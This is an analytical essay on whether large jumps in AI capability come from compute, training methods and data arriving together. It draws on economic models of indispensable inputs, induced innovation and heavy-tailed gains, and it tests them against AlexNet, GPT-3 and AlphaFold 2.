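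*Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013), an account of a lecture by the statistician, explains that the birthday problem has the same feature. If birthdays fall at random on C days, a group of about 1.2√C people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. For a 365-day year, that is 23 people. If birthdays one day apart also count, 14 people are enough.

Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller set out the mathematics in a 1989 paper, *Methods for Studying Coincidences*. Their "law of truly large numbers" is that with enough opportunities, even very unlikely events tend to happen. Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, quotes their example of a woman who won a lottery twice. The chance of a particular person doing this was 1 in 17 trillion, but the chance of somebody doing it within seven years was better than even.

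The 0.6% chance also depends on naming the three kinds of breakthrough in advance. Suppose any three of ten kinds would impress people just as much, such as faster memory, a new optimizer or a new source of synthetic text. If each kind still arrives once in five years, at least three of the ten arrive in 27% of years. This matters for histories of AI because historians choose which kinds to count after the event.

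### When the last input completes the set

The model changes a great deal if developers can't use each breakthrough on arrival. Economists have a standard way to describe production in which every part is indispensable. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. With capital held fixed, output is proportional to

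q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives one task. If any q is zero, the output is zero, however good the others are. Each improvement is also worth more when the other tasks go well.

Suppose that the three AI inputs are indispensable in this sense and that developers start with none of them. Any input that arrives early stays idle until all three have arrived. With three kinds still to come, the first arrives after 5/3 years on average. The second takes another 5/2 years and the third another 5, so the set is complete after about 9.2 years on average. The first input is idle for 7.5 of those years.

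If the process then starts again from nothing, a joint release of all three happens about once in nine years instead of once in 170. The inventions are no closer together than before, and all three arrive within a single year in only about 3% of these releases.

The wait grows with the number of indispensable inputs. With ten, the last would arrive after 14.6 years on average. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy and argues that the large gains from AI will be delayed until the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

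Some empirical evidence also suggests that a component's value depends on what else is available. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016) studied components and products in three sectors, including cooking, and measured a component's usefulness by the number of products people could make with it. A component's usefulness relative to others changed with the number of components people already had.

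Gans and Goldfarb show in *O-Ring Automation* that when output depends on the product of task qualities, firms may need to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. A single decision to adopt can therefore cause a joint release without a breakthrough that year.

### What hardware gains while it waits

Hardware keeps improving while it waits for the other inputs. At 1.4 times a year, 7.5 years of improvement multiplies it by

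1.4^7.5 ≈ 12.5

The rate is reasonable but uncertain. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) found that the performance of AI chips grew by 36% a year, which would give a factor of 10. Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which would give a factor of 20. The 90% interval for that estimate, 36% to 66% a year, would give a factor of 10 to 45.

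This calculation applies when cheap hardware is the first of the three to arrive. If it is equally likely to be first, second or last, its average wait is only 4.2 years, which amounts to about a factor of 4 in improvement.

Waits also vary a lot. When hardware comes first, the median wait is 6.1 years, long enough for a gain of about 8, but one wait in ten is longer than 15 years, long enough for a gain of about 150. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) derives the general result that if a quantity grows exponentially for an exponentially distributed time, its final size follows a power law. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) describes how economists use the same mechanism to explain why sizes vary so much.

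Here the chance that the gain exceeds a large number G is proportional to G^(−0.6), where 0.6 is the arrival rate, 0.2, divided by the growth rate, log 1.4. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, because rare, enormous values contribute too much. The average gain is therefore infinite, and the factor of 12.5 is the gain in a wait of average length. The model also implies that in one case out of a hundred, a 7,000-fold improvement would sit idle for 26 years, which nobody would allow.

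### Partial use, decay and people who notice

Few inputs are useless alone. In the running example, the old chips, method and dataset can be treated as poor substitutes, with qualities of 1/10, 1/4 and 1/3 of the new ones. Kremer's product then starts at 1/120, and each new input multiplies it by 10, 4 or 3 on arrival, without having to wait for the others. Gains that multiply therefore don't produce a joint release unless the inputs also do little until the others arrive.

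The table compares cases between these extremes. The chips arrive first, with their initial gain of 10, and improve by another factor of 12.5 while the method and the dataset are still missing. The full set is then worth about 1,500 times the old system. "Half" means that developers can use half of each gain, measured in orders of magnitude, before the set is complete, so a hundredfold gain is only tenfold at first. The table gives the geometric mean of the two possible jumps where the size depends on whether the method or the dataset comes last.

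| Share of each gain usable early | Jump when the last input arrives | Time to grow as much at twelvefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500× | 35 months |
| Half | 72× | 21 months |
| Nine-tenths | 6.4× | 9 months |
| All | 3.5× | 6 months |

If developers can use half of each gain early, the jump is about 20 times smaller, but it still equals almost two years of growth. Before the jump, they have had a 21-fold improvement, spread over the years of waiting.

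For compute, the lower rows are probably more realistic. In the example based on the corrected Chinchilla law, a hundredfold increase in compute without new text kept 65% of its value, measured in orders of magnitude. If developers can reuse text as effectively as Muennighoff and colleagues estimated, the share is about 95%. The top row is a better fit for extra text without extra compute, and for problems with checkable answers when developers have no method that can learn from them.

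Stored methods and data can also go out of date. A training trick may depend on a network design that developers have since abandoned, and hard problems may become too easy to improve a newer model. If each stored method or dataset lasts five years on average, and cheap hardware stays available, completing the set takes 12.7 years instead of 9.2. Joint releases become rarer, and their methods and data tend to be more recent.

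Researchers may also notice the idle input and look for the missing ones. If the first arrival makes them twice as likely to find each of the others in any given year, its average wait falls from 7.5 years to 3.75, and hardware improves only 3.5-fold in that time. The longest waits also become much rarer, and the average gain is now finite, at about 11. The incentive to search should grow with the size of the idle gain, so the model is least believable when it predicts the largest jumps.

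### Does a very large jump suggest several causes?

An unusually large jump may or may not be good evidence that several things came together, depending on how the sizes of the separate contributions are distributed.

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines asking 50 students for their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. If the heights add up to an unusually large total, many of the students are probably fairly tall. If the followers add up to about a million, one student is probably a celebrity. Heights have a light-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are exceedingly rare, while follower counts have a heavy-tailed one. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, the chance that n independent contributions add up to more than a very large total t is approximately

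n × P(one contribution exceeds t)

Nearly all the ways to reach the total involve a single huge contribution. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) describes the other contributions as negligible.

Suppose three inputs each independently contribute some years of progress, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x years. The chance that at least one exceeds 20 years is about 0.75%. The chance that all three exceed 6.7 years, a third of 20, is about 0.001%, or some 650 times smaller. A single dominant input is therefore the first explanation to check for a 20-year jump.

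The result applies to sums, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. It therefore applies to gains that multiply only if their logarithms are heavy-tailed, not just the gains themselves. Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, show that if the logarithms have sufficiently light tails, a very large product usually comes from factors of about equal size. For example, if the logarithms follow a bell curve, a thousandfold total gain from three similar inputs most likely consists of three gains of about tenfold each.

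Gains that follow a power law are the borderline case, since their logarithms are exponentially distributed. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) shows that two such logarithms are equally likely to divide a large total in any proportion. Measured in orders of magnitude, a thousandfold gain from two inputs is therefore as likely to split near 1,000 and 1 as near 32 and 32. So even when gains vary this widely, one of them won't necessarily dominate the product.

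There is too little evidence to say which case describes AI. In the extrapolated estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, which looks like one dominant contribution. By contrast, most of the 77 records in the nanoGPT speedrun were small improvements.

*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) shows that the single-jump result can fail when the contributions are dependent, as they could be if one breakthrough led researchers to others.

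Even when a large product is most likely to come from several moderate gains, those gains still have to arrive together. The three kinds of breakthrough bring a total of 0.6 arrivals a year. If one arrival in a hundred were worth a factor of 120 alone, jumps of that size would occur in about 0.6% of years, as often as the triple coincidence in the running example. So if breakthroughs are used as soon as they arrive, convergence is the better explanation only if fewer than one in a hundred is that large. If the inputs had instead sat idle until they could be used together, a joint release would be about 18 times more common, which would favour convergence much more strongly.

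The two explanations are easy to confuse because when a set is completed, only the last input is new that year, and people may credit it with everything the earlier ones contribute. Developers could tell them apart by training with the new input on the old compute and data (or, if the new input is a dataset, with the old compute and method). A dominant breakthrough should reproduce most of the jump under those conditions, whereas the last piece of an indispensable set should produce almost no gain.

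## Whether cheap compute causes new methods and datasets

Breakthroughs in hardware, methods and data may not be independent, because cheap chips give people a reason to look for ways to use them. Economists call this *induced innovation*, an idea John Hicks introduced in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, for example, they design machines that save labour.

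Applied to AI, this predicts that when chips become cheap, inventors will look for methods that use a lot of compute to save text and researchers' time, which have become expensive by comparison. One such method is to train several models on the same text and average their predictions, as Kim and colleagues did. Inventors would have less reason to look for methods that save compute, such as the one worth a factor of 4 in the running example.

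There is also a force in the opposite direction. In *Directed Technical Change*, the economist Daron Acemoglu separates a price effect, which favours inventions for scarce inputs, from a market size effect, which favours inventions for abundant ones. A method that makes every chip 10% more productive helps a developer more if it has ten times as many chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger. In Acemoglu's model, the quality of methods that improve compute, relative to methods that improve data, is in the long run proportional to

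(compute/data)^(σ − 1)

Cheap compute leads inventors to find better ways of using compute if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and data, is above 1, and ways of getting more from data if σ is below 1. The Chinchilla law gave an elasticity of about 0.75 between model size and text. If the elasticity between compute and text were the same, ten times as much compute per token would shift the balance toward data-saving methods by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

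Unless σ is exactly 1, the new methods raise the value of compute relative to data in both cases, because getting more out of the same text makes the extra chips more useful. Methods developed in response to cheap compute should therefore combine with it better than methods that coincide with it by chance.

### Energy prices and patents

The best-known test of induced innovation is Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how inventors responded to energy prices. Popp sorted the patents by application date, which is close to when inventors do the research. He measured each field's share of all successful domestic applications, so that a general rise in patenting wouldn't look like a response to energy prices. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful each field's existing knowledge was to later inventors.

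Inventors responded quickly, applying for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975 (Popp 2003, *Lessons From Patents*). Across 11 technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5%. Half of the effect came within 3.7 years, and the average lag was 4.9 years (the 2003 paper swaps the labels of these two figures). Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same response in 18 OECD countries over 30 years, where a 10% rise in average energy prices over the previous five years increased the number of green innovations by 3.4%.

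Patenting in most of the fields Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since later energy patents were less likely to be cited and so seem to have been less useful to other inventors. A burst of invention caused by an incentive can therefore end while the incentive is still growing.

Some of the burst may have come from ideas that already existed. Popp (1999), in the working-paper version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, suggests that inventors took some ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. *Fueling the innovative process* describes a similar finding by another team, in which higher prices had little effect on overall technical progress but brought to market efficient models that were already feasible. In these cases, the price change released an overhang of existing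 methods. Popp also estimated that new inventions accounted for only about a third of the change in energy use after a price change, with the rest coming from substituting other inputs for energy.

### Ripe ideas and lucky ones

A rival view is that discoveries come once the necessary knowledge exists, regardless of prices. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1922 paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Robert Merton found 261 such cases in 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily.

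Under this view, separate discoveries can still have a common cause. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Cheap chips could likewise prompt separate discoveries in AI. But they might not speed up a discovery if the missing preconditions are theorems or experimental results.

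Luck can also produce simultaneous discoveries. If many people work on each problem and the number who solve it varies randomly around an average of one, 37% of problems remain unsolved, 37% have a single discoverer and 26% have several. About 42% of the solved problems would then have several discoverers, even if all the problems were equally ready to be solved. A list of simultaneous discoveries can't rule this out, because it omits problems solved by one person or by nobody. Such a list also covers only cases where several people made the same invention, whereas a joint release requires different ones.

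Popp found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge each had a strong effect on patenting, so prices and ripeness may both matter.

The history of neural networks is harder to explain by cheap compute alone. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a network, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Compute was scarce all three times, but the method became useful for large networks only once the right kind of compute was cheap.

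### The hardware lottery

Hooker says an idea wins the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Training a neural network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this because they worked through instructions one at a time and kept moving data to and from memory. Some engineers built special chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving them.

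Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films, turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that classified cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Demand for video games determined when these chips became available, and Hooker calls the arrival of suitable hardware a fluke. But once researchers had the chips, they had a strong reason to return to neural networks.

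Cheap compute helps some methods more than others. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect other designs, such as models that generate text by gradually refining a noisy draft. A hardware release can therefore leave some methods unused and make others look better than they would on different chips.

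New methods can also lead to new hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for chips that aren't widely available yet, which would also help create a market for those chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. A chip makes commercial sense only if people will need it for more than three years, so designers prefer to support well-established methods.

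Better methods can also raise spending on existing chips, because they make large training runs more rewarding. In an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving rapidly. So better methods needn't reduce spending, although investors might have spent more even without them.

Cheap compute gives developers a strong reason to collect more data, since extra text is worth little until they have the compute to use it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run with Chinchilla's balance of model size and text, and chips then become ten times cheaper. With enough new text, another $100 million would buy the full benefit of ten times the compute. Without new text, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that matching that result would take 20 times the original compute and cost $200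 million. The new text is therefore worth up to $100 million to the developer, so somebody will probably try to find or make it.

### How much compute past inventions needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether researchers need much compute to find better methods. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, or five to six days at full speed.

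A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check that the result is the same without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for dividing a model among many chips required about 600 times the computing speed of the Transformer machine.

If regulators had limited each of the 36 innovations to the compute used to train GPT-2, about half would still have been possible. A limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips would also have allowed about half. This suggests that researchers could have found many important methods without cheap compute.

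But among new methods that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used rose 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain less than 30% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Larger research budgets probably explain much of the rest. If the trend continues, a typical method of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

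Barnett counted only the experiments that the original papers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests that showed a method still worked on large models. Both omissions make invention look less dependent on compute than it was. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, and might have looked for different methods. His figures also can't show whether anyone would have looked for a method such as the Transformer without expecting to train much larger models later.

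### Can compute replace researchers?

Cheap compute can speed up discovery only if it makes existing researchers more productive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the more easily compute can replace researchers, the more the companies should have increased their compute per employee in response.

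The first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and researchers are good substitutes. The second assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments researchers can run near the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. The second model's estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

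The estimate of induced innovation depends heavily on the choice of model. Suppose research compute rises tenfold and the number of researchers stays the same. In the first model, total research effort rises about 4.6-fold if the two inputs start with equal weight. In the second, research effort doesn't rise if the final training runs also become ten times larger, because the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

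We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments almost constant in the second model. That model also has training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why it fits the data so closely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That ratio is very different from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the categories may not match.

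### Methods that researchers look for because runs are growing

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that cheap compute affects the kind of methods researchers find as well as the number. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress came from methods that help more on larger runs. This may be because good methods tend to have this property, or because researchers looked for such methods, expecting runs to keep growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they would have had little reason to look for a method that helps only at a hundred times the scale, and no way to check that it worked. They might instead have found better methods for small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today.

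The paper offers this as a possibility and doesn't test it. If it is right, researchers would find most methods for huge training runs during or after the growth in compute, so a large stock of them is unlikely to exist before the chips arrive. The steep advantage of Transformers over LSTMs would also be poor evidence of what a sudden hardware release would do, because it arose when researchers could see the growth coming.

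### Why a common cause may produce small clusters

When releases share a cause, they come closer together, but unused inputs have less time to build up. The table extends the earlier model, in which all three inputs are indispensable and cheap chips arrive first, to a range of responses by researchers. The first column gives the factor by which the chips' arrival raises the yearly rate at which researchers find each missing input.

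| Increase in the rate of discovery | Average wait for the full set | Chip improvement over that wait | Average time between joint releases | Full set within 12 months of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years | 12.5× | 9.2 years | 3% |
| 2× | 3.8 years | 3.5× | 5.4 years | 11% |
| 5× | 1.5 years | 1.7× | 3.2 years | 40% |
| 10× | 9 months | 1.3× | 2.4 years | 75% |

A strong response makes joint releases almost four times as common and removes most of the extra hardware gain. The table may still overstate the size of joint releases because it keeps the breakthroughs at 10, 4 and 3. If compute becomes cheaper gradually, researchers can respond to each small price drop with a small change in method or a slightly larger dataset. Progress in all three inputs would then be strongly correlated without any large jump.

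The energy results suggest a fairly weak and slow response. If AI discoveries responded to falling compute prices as energy patents responded to rising energy prices, a tenfold fall would eventually make the rate of discoveries 2.3 times higher, but only 15% higher in the first year. The chance that both a method and a dataset follow the chips within 12 months would rise from 3.3% to 4.2%, and the chance that both follow within five years would rise from 40% to 57%. AI researchers can probably respond faster than the inventors of solar panels, since they can test many ideas in days. But if they responded at anything like the pace Popp found for energy patents, the resulting clusters would be spread over several years.

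A large cluster could still form if something delayed the response, such as a trade restriction that kept people with a good method from getting the chips they need. A shortage of chips could even encourage people to develop methods that become more powerful when more hardware is released later. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and the main innovations it used should also improve much larger training runs.

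### Telling cause from chance

If cheap compute causes new methods, the methods should tend to appear a fairly consistent time after the price of compute falls. Independent breakthroughs would be just as likely to appear before a price fall as after it. But researchers can prepare for cheaper chips in advance, so a method that appears slightly before a price fall could still be a response to it. Chip designers also respond to new methods, in which case cheaper compute would follow the methods by a few years.

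The dates of the original papers would help to separate invention from release. If researchers published a method long before chips became cheap, and developers adopted it soon after prices fell, cheap compute probably caused only the adoption. The kind of method is also evidence, because methods that cheap compute brought about should be suited to it, whereas unrelated discoveries would show no such pattern.

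Discoveries made where compute was scarce are the most useful evidence against the view that cheap compute is a strong cause of new methods and datasets. Scarcity here depends on the compute researchers had available and expected to have soon, which can be very different from what their experiments used. The Transformer experiments needed only eight chips, but the researchers worked at Google, which had vastly more. Comparable methods discovered at a laboratory with no prospect of larger runs would be much better evidence.

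Differences between countries could provide a natural experiment. The shale boom made natural gas cheaper in North America than elsewhere, and energy economists compared the inventions that followed. Restrictions on chip exports create a similar difference in access to compute. If methods kept improving equally fast in restricted and unrestricted countries, cheap compute would be a less likely cause of the improvement. However, Barnett expects the restrictions to cause little slowdown, because rival countries already have enough hardware for most current research on methods.

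The most direct test would be for an AI company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but recognize it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, with twice the researchers, and with both. If they expected little from extra compute without more researchers, falling chip prices alone would be unlikely to produce a burst of new methods.

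## Past cases in which compute, data and method came together

Compute, data and method have seemed to arrive at once several times in the history of AI. This section compares four of those cases by when each input became available, how long it went unused, how far the result jumped above the earlier trend, and whether there were intermediate steps. All four are famous successes, so this sample will make convergence look more common than it is.

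### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, research teams built programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

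Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their original paper, report that training the network on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Nvidia sold these cards to video gamers. The computer stood in Alex Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

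The oldest input was the network design. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image and so needs far fewer parameters than a network that treats each part separately. Yann LeCun developed such networks in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says that AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The big difference was size. AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's 1998 network, which had 60,000.

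Graphics chips became practical for this work in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a system for running general programs on them. Before that, researchers had to rewrite every calculation as drawing operations. CUDA attracted little interest at first, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009.

The dataset, ImageNet, came last. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building it in 2007 and published it in 2009 with 14 million labelled images. She had planned to hire students to label them, but calculated that they would need more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut that to two years. So the dataset itself depended on another input, a cheap way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes each.

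By 2012, the network design had been available for more than twenty years, CUDA for five and ImageNet for three. Li later described AlexNet as the moment when "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time".

The waits look shorter if we count the things the Toronto team actually used. The GTX 580 went on sale in late 2010, and the simple activation function they chose had come into use for such networks only around 2010. In a small test, a network with the traditional function needed six times as many passes over the data to reach the same training error, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without the newer one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorization, was new in 2012, so the complete set of inputs had been available for hardly any time before the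 team used it.

### Which inputs AlexNet needed

Nobody ran a controlled experiment in 2012 with each input removed in turn, but other teams' results come close to one.

The winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests both used support vector machines, an older method that finds boundaries between categories, rather than neural networks. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms. A forecaster who had tested ImageNet with the methods popular at the time would have concluded that it was of little use.

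Training AlexNet would have taken too long without graphics cards. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at a Swiss laboratory found that an older graphics card trained their networks 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. At that rate, one AlexNet run, which took two cards five to six days, would have taken a single processor more than 400 days. Krizhevsky, a graduate student, retrained the network repeatedly over about a year while he adjusted it. Doing that on ordinary processors would have been practical only for a company that had thousands of them, such as Google.

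The remaining test is to keep the chips and the neural network but remove ImageNet, which several groups had effectively done before 2012. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft ran convolutional networks on graphics chips to read documents, with modest speedups. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used graphics chips to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet would have, in about a day instead of several weeks. That network learned from unlabelled data, and it didn't transform image recognition. Also in 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto trained a speech recognizer with CUDA, and the results were good enough that he told an audience of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

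In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) went back to a plain network without convolutions and trained it with backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm". They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and randomly stretched, rotated and bent every digit before each pass, so the network was almost never trained on the same image twice. Their largest network had 12 million parameters and trained for almost five days on one gaming graphics card. It misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated.

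This was already a small joint release of compute and data, used with a method from the 1980s. The data cost almost nothing because the computer made it by distorting existing images. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that advances in hardware might matter more than advances in algorithms.

The following year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported that averaging several such networks lowered the error to 0.31%. The group also returned to convolutional networks, and in 2011 its program DanNet won four image recognition contests. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group, writes in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that in one of them, on traffic signs, DanNet made half as many errors as people did and a sixth as many as the best method without neural networks. AlexNet's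 lead was much smaller, as it made a little over half as many errors as its runner-up. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported record results on many other image collections in February 2012, eight months before the Toronto team presented AlexNet.

Neural networks on graphics chips could therefore produce large gains without ImageNet, and anyone who followed the smaller contests could see it. Hsu observes that the results on small datasets didn't sway the field of computer vision. ImageNet showed the advantage on a problem that everybody in the field considered hard, which explains why researchers adopted the method so suddenly. It also supplied the images to train a much larger network, and only this second contribution was a gain in capability.

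The contest's 1.2 million ImageNet images were too few for AlexNet, which tended to memorize them, so the Toronto team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies, 2,048 variants of each image. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. Five of them, trained only on contest images, together had an error rate of 16.4%. Adding two that had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images lowered it to 15.3%. The team expected further gains simply from waiting for faster chips and larger datasets.

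### How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend

AlexNet looks less exceptional when we measure it in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses 16.4% as AlexNet's error rate. The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points in one year. AlexNet improved on the 2011 result by 9.4 points, almost four years of progress at that rate. It came one year later, so it was about three years ahead. AI Impacts also measured progress by the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which put AlexNet four and six years ahead respectively. It considers these scales more plausible, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%.

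All three figures are below ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a substantial discontinuity. But a trend based on two contests is very fragile. The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the winner in 2011, so the older methods had stopped improving. If we include 2012 in the trend, the older methods' rate of progress halves and AlexNet is 8 to 13 years ahead, depending on the scale.

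The same arithmetic can also exaggerate tiny gains. The best error rate on MNIST fell from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.39% in 2006. The plain network that reached 0.35% in 2010 was about eight years ahead of that trend, but it misclassified only four fewer of the 10,000 test digits than the best 2006 system.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) extends AI Impacts' earlier survey to 37 trends and reports ten events in the history of technology that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet's jump was far smaller on all of these measures.

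### Large language models

The language models that led to ChatGPT also combined three inputs. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. In the same year, Google and Nvidia released accelerators, chips with circuits designed for the arithmetic in neural networks. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, web text had been available for twelve years and the other two inputs for three.

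Here the intermediate steps are easy to find. OpenAI's first GPT, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters and was trained on books. GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion and was trained on web pages. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft followed over the next year with models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 but about ten times as many as Microsoft's model, which was only three months older.

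We can roughly estimate the jump by applying AI Impacts' method to LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage. GPT-2 scored 63.2%, and a year later Microsoft's model scored 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples of the task, about a year and a half ahead of the trend set by those two scores. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it scored 86.4%, about three and a half years ahead. The year-and-a-half estimate is the fairer comparison because the earlier models had no examples either, but it leaves out GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples, which was much of what made the model impressive.

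The time horizon, a broader measure, shows no clear break around 2020. In METR's original measurements, a single trend, doubling about every seven months, fits models from GPT-2 in 2019 into the first years of ChatGPT, although the data has very few points before 2022.

So a joint release can transform a field without a large jump in any one year. The Transformer's advantage probably grew with compute, but developers increased compute in many steps, so the interaction between method and compute raised performance only a little with each new model.

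Developers also left part of the data unused. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two for each parameter, while the corrected Chinchilla law recommends about twenty. By that law, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of the compute. The text existed, and OpenAI had discarded most of its raw web pages as low in quality. Developers didn't know the right balance between model size and training data until DeepMind worked it out in 2022. This part of the data overhang came into use about two years after the event that supposedly released it.

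### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have collected protein shapes worked out by experiment since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures by 2020. AlphaFold 2 also used huge databases of protein sequences without known shapes, which grew rapidly as sequencing became cheap. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across related species, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape. The network combined this information through attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer. DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on accelerators equivalent to roughly 100 to 200 graphics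 chips, which was modest for a large AI company in 2020.

The best measure of the jump comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that biologists have determined but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100. For the hardest ones, the best team's typical score was around 40 in 2016, after a decade of little progress. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

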